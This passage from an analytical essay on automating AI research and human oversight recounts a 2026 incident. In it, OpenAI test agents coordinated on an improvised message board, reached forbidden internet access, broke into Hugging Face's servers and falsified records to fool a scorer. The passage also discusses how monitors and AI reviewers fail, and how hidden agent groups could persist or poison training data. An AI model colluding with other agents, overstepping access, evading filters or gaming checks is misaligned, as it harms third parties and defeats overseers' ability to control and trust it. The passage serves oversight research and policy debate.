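| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know about the board or grasp its importance |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test and to the agents' message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
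| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in |

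The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took about another week to realise that its own agents were responsible. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw the forbidden communication. OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

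The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied part of a private dataset to a public page. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. According to Patel, Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core groups of servers, but even that did not stop the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face dropped by the morning of 12 July, partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs. The attack began to fade before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

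The incident also shows a weakness in the simple survival model, which treats noticing a flaw and removing it as a single event. OpenAI's staff noticed part of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time the agents later carried on. If d is the chance that people both notice a flaw and deal with it, d may be much lower than we would guess from the number of alerts.

### How far the agents got

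Several early steps in the inheritance chain occurred. Training rewarded cheating, OpenAI failed to remove the habit, and the resulting model harmed another company. OpenAI later found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs. Because this rise happened while people were training a single model, it shows that a flaw can get worse unnoticed during training, but not that a flawed model can pass its habits to a successor.

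There is no good evidence that the agents' behaviour reached a later generation. OpenAI stopped work on models derived from the research model, which ended any inheritance through them, whether or not they had already inherited anything. It also plans to filter synthetic data more strictly and to test models that it uses to teach other models, so it evidently considers inheritance a risk worth guarding against. Agents running a different internal model did benefit from the earlier agents' actions, although not by inheriting a flaw. On 19 July, they found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service.

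The agents also made little effort to hide from people. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed an interest in tampering with records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful, small-scale falsifications, but whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. This makes the incident less alarming than a deliberate attempt to escape supervision, though Cotra thinks the same agents might have targeted human reviewers if they had expected people to check for cheating. Her team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and she admits the team would have been vulnerable if it had lied to them.

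In the period that Cotra's team studied, the agents do not seem to have had permission to start new agents, and nobody has reported a hidden group that kept running after OpenAI intervened. Cotra describes how such a group could complete the inheritance route by recruiting each new model as the company finished it, or by poisoning the model's training data, while the company handed over more and more of its research to AI. She thinks agents will quite likely be able to set up a hidden group within six months unless security improves dramatically. Her scenario still requires the group to avoid discovery for several generations of models, which is much harder than going unnoticed during a week of testing.

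The incident also provides evidence about untested capabilities, because testing each agent by itself would have underestimated what the agents could do together. OpenAI was looking for dangerous hacking skills, but it had designed the test for agents working separately. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the others. The group's abilities still fell well short of the mass-casualty capabilities that Clymer and colleagues fear.

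### Failed supervision or a faulty test

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the incident as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI accepts much of this criticism and acknowledges that weaknesses in its response to early signs contributed to the attack. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training afterwards.

The milder interpretation is that a contained fault in a test set-up produced behaviour that would be very unlikely elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. When OpenAI later ran the same test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, models were over a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the attack,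 said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

The faulty set-up only partly explains why these agents went so far. In May, agents had already tried to get around their restrictions during ordinary training, when one could not open the files for a spreadsheet task and another was missing a file of protein data. "Contained" is also a strange word for an attack that reached another company, which discovered it before OpenAI did. The better argument for the milder view is that the harm was limited and that OpenAI was able to withdraw the model once it understood what had happened.

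The problem lasted for weeks because supervision failed, although that failure had little to do with AI replacing the people who would have noticed. Staff saw important parts of what was happening, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests put those observations together in time. Having more people read transcripts might not have helped unless one of them also understood what the earlier alerts meant.

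OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring to tests like this one, and says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack in detail, so the monitors might give much less warning of a new kind of misbehaviour.

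## Whether AI systems can do the supervising

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack partly by having software watch more of its agents' work. Skeptics who reject premise 4, that no adequate substitute for human supervision will be ready in time, would do the same throughout AI development. A company that buys more computing power can run more agents and more AI reviewers, so supervision could grow with the work.

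Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues give two definitions. Amodei and co-authors (2016) define it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI. Bowman and co-authors (2022) define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. People may therefore lack either the time to check the work or the ability to judge it. Frontier companies are already short of time to check it. An AI reviewer no better than a competent engineer would help a great deal with that shortage, but very little with work that competent engineers cannot judge.

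### Critique, debate and monitoring

The simplest method is critique. One model does a piece of work, another looks for faults in it, and a person decides whether the criticism is right. The person can then check a single claim, such as that a program deletes the wrong file when two files share a name, instead of searching 600 lines of code for faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics can also invent problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so critics will not necessarily catch a larger share of faults as models improve.

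In debate, which Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question. They respond to each other's arguments over several rounds, and then a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks a winner. If a company uses debate for training, the winner gets the reward. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that training favours honesty. But a dishonest debater may still win by hiding a false step in an argument too complicated for the judge to follow.

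Automated monitoring checks how an agent worked as well as what it produced. A monitoring model reads the agent's code, the commands it ran, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). The monitor flags suspicious records, which a person or another model then examines in full. This works best if the agent's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI considers it an open question whether such monitoring can remain reliable, and recent systems have generally become harder to oversee.

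### What the experiments have found

Debate between AI models can help people correct their mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 decisions from non-experts about obscure scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers instead, accuracy did not improve.

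Participants chose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time. After the debate, they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. This was a demanding test of whether debate corrects errors, because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Even so, a company could not rely on a judge this inaccurate to approve a training run. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

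*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate when people judged claims about COVID-19. A single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. A manager who reads one AI's summary of another's work is in much the same position.

People cannot judge every debate, so supervision needs AI judges to keep up with the amount of work. Results with AI judges are mixed. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

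Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge whether stronger models had solved programming and logic problems correctly. They compared judges that read only the solver's defence of its answer with judges that also read a critique of it. In three of five pairings of models, the critique raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no measurable difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it, but five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so a company may not need a full debate.

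A computer could check the answers to these problems, but much of AI research lacks answers that can be checked this way. Elasky and colleagues also cite work by Engels and co-authors, who tested oversight in four kinds of game. For a given difference in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

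Debate may also improve how models behave after training. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) provides the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which debaters became better at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank methods of scalable oversight for agents in production.

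Human reviewers given AI help may correct the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rises. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this with the kinds of help it tested, based on 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-relevant tasks. Suppose that people get 80 cases out of 100 right alone and 88 with AI help. If the 12 cases they still miss are the same 12 the AI misses, the company has lost its independent check on the AI, but a test of overall accuracy would show only the improvement.

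### AI review in the laboratories

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI system reviews every pull request at OpenAI. The system can search the whole codebase and run programs to check suspected problems. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz presents this as scalable oversight in practice. If scalable oversight includes AI critique, Bodkin and colleagues' claim that there is no documented production use of it at a frontier company is too broad.

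Anthropic also has teams of AI agents review nearly every pull request, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* reports that the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Bodkin and colleagues may still be right about debate, and AI code review has not yet been shown to be capable of supervising work too advanced for people to judge.

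The companies have documented that they use AI review, but have published less about what it misses. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that its cloud coding agent writes by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code. Some of these changes will have fixed serious bugs and others minor ones. Trębacz and colleagues also tested how many bugs the reviewer could find, but the test included only bugs that people had already identified. They chose to let the reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that keeps interrupting them for nothing. That is sensible for ordinary software, but in AI development a missed flaw can do far more harm than a false alarm.

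### A reviewer with the author's blind spots

In the illustrative team that merges 8,000 code changes a week, human reviewers miss about 7.7 of the eight serious flaws that arise each week. An AI reviewer could read all the changes. If it catches 90% of the flaws that people miss, about 0.8 a week still get through, roughly as many as before output rose eightfold.

Many more flaws get through if the reviewer shares the author's blind spots. A model that misunderstood a requirement when writing the code may make the same mistake when checking it. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the remaining flaws, about 5.4 go undetected each week.

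Running more copies of the same reviewer helps only with flaws it misses by chance. Suppose 60% of flaws are ones the reviewer never catches, and it has a 75% chance of catching each of the others, for an overall catch rate of 30%. Five copies would catch nearly all of the 40% that a single copy sometimes catches and none of the rest.

| AI review | Share of remaining flaws caught | Flaws that slip through per week |
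|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7.7 |
| One reviewer with few blind spots | 90% | 0.8 |
| One reviewer that shares the author's blind spots | 30% | 5.4 |
| Five copies of that reviewer | 40% | 4.6 |

A catch rate of 30% is plausible. Anthropic found in a retrospective test that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had already escaped the company's other checks, so they were probably harder to find than most. The company describes the engineers who wrote them as some of the best in the field, so the AI reviewer adds a real safeguard even at that rate.

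OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and to review code. Its reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code. This could mean that the writer and reviewer share blind spots, although the two sets of bugs may have differed in difficulty. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, judging by how often its comments lead to changes.

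Using different models does not remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. They calculate that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives this result:

equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

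Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only about 4.6 independent ones, and adding more judges would never raise that to five.

Better models may have more blind spots in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so AI review could still become more reliable. But agreement among several models would be weaker evidence than it looks.

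### Automated alignment researchers

AI could also help make models safer. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, AI agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on a wider set of problems (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

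They chose ten common failures: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, and concealing uncertainty. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score from separate software, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

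share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A model that improves from 60 to 90 out of 100 has closed 75% of the gap. The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the models' general abilities, as measured by three tests.

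For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve their results.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not see how their ideas scored or revise them, while the agents got a score after every attempt and submitted roughly 150 methods per failure. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also favours the agents, since some of the winning methods will have been lucky. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, and the human proposals closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and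 colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is the best sign so far that a weaker model can help align its successor. However, the 65% covers only the ten chosen failures and comes from the same kind of test on which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the scores.

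The study is strong evidence that AI can fix failures that people have good tests for, at least in small models. If a company can measure a model's bad behavior, it may not need many human researchers to reduce it, which would block one step in the inheritance route to catastrophe.

It leaves open what happens with failures that nobody has thought to measure, because the agents then have no score to improve. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a company could write a test for unauthorised cooperation between agents and set automated researchers to work on it, but somebody first had to notice the behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest training a model to predict new kinds of failure from earlier generations.

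In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about errors that both people and AI agents miss. Much of alignment research depends on judgements that have no clear test, such as whether the evidence justifies trusting a new model. Automated researchers could make a convincing but mistaken case for trusting it, even without trying to deceive anyone, and leave the company confident that it had solved a problem when it had not.

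Chen and colleagues had AI monitors check the agents' work for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8, judging other copies of itself, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, while some had tried to disguise a forbidden method. About 43 agents cheated if the monitoring caught 90% of the cheating, and about 130 did if it caught 30%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitoring caught most cases, because the model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but the company warns that this may not be true of future models.

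### Who checks the checker

A company that relies on an AI reviewer needs a reason to trust it. The company could have another AI check the reviewer, but then it would need a reason to trust that AI too. However many checks it adds, its confidence depends on the last one. Critics of AI supervision call for human understanding partly because they see no other reliable final check.

The regress objection is weaker for ordinary mistakes. Companies already trust human auditors without hiring endless layers of auditors to check them, and a reviewer that misses one flaw in ten is still useful. The objection is stronger if the reviewer is misaligned, because it could catch thousands of ordinary bugs and still let through the one that serves its aims. After the Hugging Face attack, a company cannot assume that an AI reviewer will stay independent of the agents it reviews.

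One reply is to use different models. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In diverse panels, the reverse was true. But diversity takes more than buying models from several companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different, cheaper kind of AI judge and finds that they share many errors. The language models also made nearly all of one such judge's confident errors, even at a high-effort setting.

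People can audit a sample of cases so that the chain of supervision ends with someone who does not depend on AI. They could concentrate on cases where the AI is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that human raters checking facts were more accurate than a model when its confidence was low, and less accurate when its confidence was high. Concentrating on unsure cases uses scarce human time well, but it would miss the mistakes that several models make confidently, so a company also needs to check some cases at random.

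Random checks find rare flaws slowly. Suppose people check a random 400 of the illustrative team's 8,000 weekly changes after AI has reviewed them all. They will find a serious flaw that the AI missed about every 36 weeks if it catches 90% of such flaws, and about every five weeks if it catches only 30%, so it could take months to tell the good reviewer from the bad one. Planting 100 known flaws would reveal the difference almost immediately, because one reviewer would catch about 90 and the other about 30. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate AI judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. But people can only plant the kinds of flaw they know about, and a misaligned reviewer might recognise the test.

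The most promising reply to the regress is that checking work can be easier than doing it. Writing a correct program may take a long search, but a single input that makes it crash proves that it is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer could catch many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Anyone can then run the failing input, so the regress ends in a result that does not depend on trusting the reviewer. But when the reviewer finds nothing, the company still has to rely on how often the reviewer catches bugs that are there.

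Much of AI development can be checked this way. A company can rerun an experiment, test whether a training program is faster, or look for test questions in the training data. It has no comparable check for whether a model will behave well once it has more power, or whether a safety test measures the right thing. AI systems can therefore already replace some human supervision of code and well-defined experiments, but they are a poor substitute for human judgement about whether to trust the next model.

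## Whether people can stay in control without checking every step

In a second reply to premise 4, some skeptics argue that people should still judge whether to trust the next model but need not check the steps that lead up to that judgement. A company may merge thousands of code changes a week, but it makes only a few large decisions, such as whether to start a training run, and laws and company rules can hold someone responsible for each one. On this view, people stay in control as long as they make those decisions well, even if nobody reads most of the code.

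Frontier companies are already moving in this direction. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption. Bodkin and colleagues report that he places Anthropic at step 3 and heading for step 4. At step 3, people manage automated development by stepping in only when something unusual comes up. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Neither step includes checking whether anyone understands the work.

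### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument of this kind. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society. But they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

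"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy. After researchers invent a new method, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and companies and laws have to adapt. Each stage can only go so fast. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to adopt new models slowly.

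These speed limits are weakest inside an AI company. Its staff can start using a new model the day it is ready, no regulator has to approve it for internal work, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals and still underestimate how quickly AI changes AI development.

They also expect people to stay in control because many of the limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model does not gain permission to prescribe drugs by becoming better at medicine. They restated this argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and for the same reason they doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

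In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (Persuasion, 2026), Narayanan divides most cognitive work into three parts of roughly equal size: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes verifying it and answering for it. AI shortens the second part. Even if that part took no time, the job would still take two-thirds as long as before, and Narayanan finds that the other two parts have grown to fill the time saved. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that this may only reflect the current stage of the technology, and that companies built around AI could hand the other two parts to AI as well.

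Results at the company that told its engineers to double their output give both men some support, since the engineers did more careful reviewing but did not keep up with the code.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and respond to harms instead of trying to predict and prevent all of them. They warn that drastic restrictions would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience is sensible for harms that people can recover from. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. But the economy survived that crash, so regulators could learn from it what to fix. The advocates' argument is about failures that might leave nobody able to fix anything.

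Another critique, the essay *ai is not normal technology* on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

### Which premises this denies, and what changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept premise 2, because they expect AI to affect society slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly. They originally denied premises 3 and 4. In the 2025 restatement they held that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which would make a flaw missed in development fairly harmless until release. They also wrote that controlling AI systems without first aligning them "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In a footnote they conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurs.

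*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026) responds to that year's events and admits three earlier mistakes: paying too little attention to risks during development and testing, being too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimating how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

Their first admission weakens the denial of premise 3, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. The second is a bigger problem for them, because they rely on institutions behaving sensibly to keep people in control, and one of the best-funded AI companies failed to do so.

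Their position on premise 4 has also shifted. They believe known methods would have prevented the attack, but they no longer consider control of more capable agents a solved problem. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI if companies and governments invest enough in it. To bring that about, they would make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They also see standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to pace AI development.

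They also claim some vindication because, as they had expected, the dangerous behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. The point about timing is fair, but this is weaker evidence that the agents were bad at hiding, because they seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer, not people.

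### The large decisions

People at an AI company still make at least four kinds of decision that can stop a project or change its course.

| Decision | What people can prevent | What they need to know to decide well |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating computing power | Any large project, including one that agents propose | What the project is for, and whether the agents are using the machines for that |
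| Starting a training run | A flawed successor, before it exists | What has changed since the last model, and how anyone checked it |
| Granting access | A model's use of code, machines or the internet | What the model has done with its access so far, alone and alongside other agents |
| Releasing a model | Harm to and by the public | Whether the safety tests measure the right things |

Control over computing power is probably the hardest to evade. Bodkin and colleagues argue that a secret project is unlikely to get far, because companies already track the output of any project that uses a lot of computing power. But the agents in the July attack did not need a secret project, because they were running in a test that people had approved.

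Decisions about access matter most for internal deployment, because it comes before any release. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Lifland and co-authors that would require a company to wait before using a new model for AI research, and would cap the computing power it uses to make models more capable. A waiting period can work even if nobody fully understands the model, since it gives problems time to appear, but it doesn't help with problems that stay hidden for longer than the wait.

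Writing a rule for when to say no is harder. Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers, and 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger.

Small decisions can also add up to a large one. If agents choose thousands of training examples, and each choice looks harmless, the agents may still shape the next model's behaviour more than the person who approves the training run. An article in the National Law Review (2026) similarly warns that a current AI system may come to make the most consequential decisions about its successor. It proposes requiring documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build the next one.

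### The pauses of July to September 2026

People at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI withdrew the models involved in the July attack and then, for two weeks, paused some of the training meant to prepare models for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

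In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

The pauses are good evidence that people can still halt AI development. Both companies stopped valuable work while AI was writing most of their code. Nobody had to read that code to stop the work, and the agents did not prevent the pauses.

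They are much weaker evidence that people will use this power in time. OpenAI withdrew the models behind the July attack only after weeks of missed warnings, and even then left one version running because it had overlooked it. The September pause also followed an incident. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet traffic and sent questions to an outside chatbot. About three weeks earlier, OpenAI had let its largest run go ahead.

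The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the skeptics' best example, because people acted on a test result before the public could use the model. Anthropic's November pause on general releases is another. But neither decision by itself ruled out internal use.

Competition also makes it harder to stay paused. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Governments can add to this pressure. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, President Trump warned that new rules would drive American companies into oblivion while China raced ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman,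 frame AI regulations now* (2026).

People inside the AI companies seem to doubt that their companies can slow down alone. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July. In the text, which Clark reproduces, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. No one yet has a reliable way to halt training runs at every company, although a single company can already halt its own.

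Bodkin and colleagues point to some pressure in the other direction, since OpenAI has joined Anthropic in promising to embed independent evaluators. Neither promise includes testing whether the staff understand the work.

### Supervision by exception in finance and nuclear power

In finance and nuclear power, people supervise complicated systems without following every step. American broker-dealers (companies that trade securities) must name the individuals who supervise their automated systems, and a company cannot escape liability by blaming its trading software. The National Law Review article suggests that AI companies do the same by naming a senior person responsible for each highly autonomous system. This person would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when to do so. Written procedures would specify how the company monitors the system, when it refers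 unusual activity to a person, and who reviews that activity. The requirements would grow with the system's autonomy, so a model that only drafts emails would need very little supervision.

Banks also have to manage the risk that their mathematical models are wrong. In their guidance, American regulators expect banks to document each model, log the serious problems that arise in use, and fix those problems consistently. A bank's directors can then see how a model has performed without repeating its calculations. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 revision of this guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

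Regulators require nuclear plant operators to pass a licensing examination showing that they understand the plant before they may run it, even though the operators did not design the reactor and automatic systems do much of the stabilizing.

These comparisons show, as skeptics argue, that a person can supervise a system without checking every step. But each also depends on somebody understanding the system, and nuclear regulators even test for that understanding. None of them is an example of people safely controlling a system they no longer understand.

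The analogy also has weaknesses that favour the advocates. Bodkin and colleagues note that such regimes cover engineered systems whose theory people understand well. A nuclear engineer can predict how a reactor will respond when its coolant heats up, but nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading its code, because that behaviour emerges from training. Reactors also change slowly, so an operator's knowledge stays useful for years, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months. Finally, frontier models increasingly recognise tests, while a reactor does not behave differently because an inspector is watching.

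Finance is a closer match to AI development than nuclear power is, because trading software changes quickly and interacts in ways nobody planned. But a trading circuit breaker can react to prices, which everyone can see, while AI companies have no equally simple measurement for detecting that a model has acquired the wrong aims.

### Approval without understanding

Advocates object that a person who approves work without understanding it has no real control, however important the decision. Skeptics can answer that executives have always approved work they could not do themselves. The head of an airline signs off on maintenance that she could not do or even inspect. She relies on the engineers' track record, on second opinions, and on the fact that engineers could lose their licences for lying to her.

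Only part of this carries over to AI agents. A company can keep records of how often agents' work fails, probably better records than it has for people. It can also get a second opinion from another model, although both models may miss the same mistakes. But the airline's head could trust her engineers partly because they had licences and reputations to lose, and an agent has neither. A track record is also least useful for the most important decision, whether to hand the company's research to a new model, because most of the record comes from older models.

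A director's authority to reject dangerous models does little if her staff don't understand the work well enough to recognise them. Suppose a company develops 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. The director rejects every model her staff warn her about, and they never raise a false alarm. If they recognise eight of the ten, she approves 92 models, two of which are dangerous, or about 2%. If they recognise only one, she has the same authority but approves 99 models, nine of which are dangerous, or about 9%. If she approved every model, the figure would be 10%.

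The skeptics are right that the director herself never needs to understand the models, as long as someone whose warnings reach her does.

Making a named person responsible might encourage that understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and co-authors (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But a person can also be blamed for a system she could neither understand nor control, which Bodkin and colleagues, using a term from Elish (2019), call a "moral crumple zone". A named supervisor who answers for 8,000 code changes a week and has no staff to examine them would be in that position. Making her responsible would do little to prevent a disaster, though the company could punish her after one.

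The two sides could agree to let companies make large decisions only when the responsible staff understand the work behind them. Companies' existing safety rules base those decisions on properties of the model, such as its scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. Bodkin and colleagues would add their comprehension audits. If the staff failed one, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work, including internal use, until the staff had closed the gaps in their understanding. This rule could be one of the stronger standards that Narayanan and Kapoor want for how AI companies govern themselves, since it would not require anyone to read every line.

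## How each side weighs the risk against the cost of keeping people involved

A company that requires its staff to understand AI research before the research continues will sometimes move more slowly than its rivals. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much of the risk human review would remove, and what would be lost by waiting. People who take public positions on this rarely give numbers for all three.

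### How seriously researchers take the risk

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite a lower count of 14, which comes from one of the paper's charts. The two counts may differ because the interviewers had to sort open-ended answers into categories, and they used Claude to do this for the charts.

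The sample probably overstates how worried AI researchers were at the time. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. They recruited another ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme, although they also asked for people who would disagree. But the interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have worried some of the doubters.

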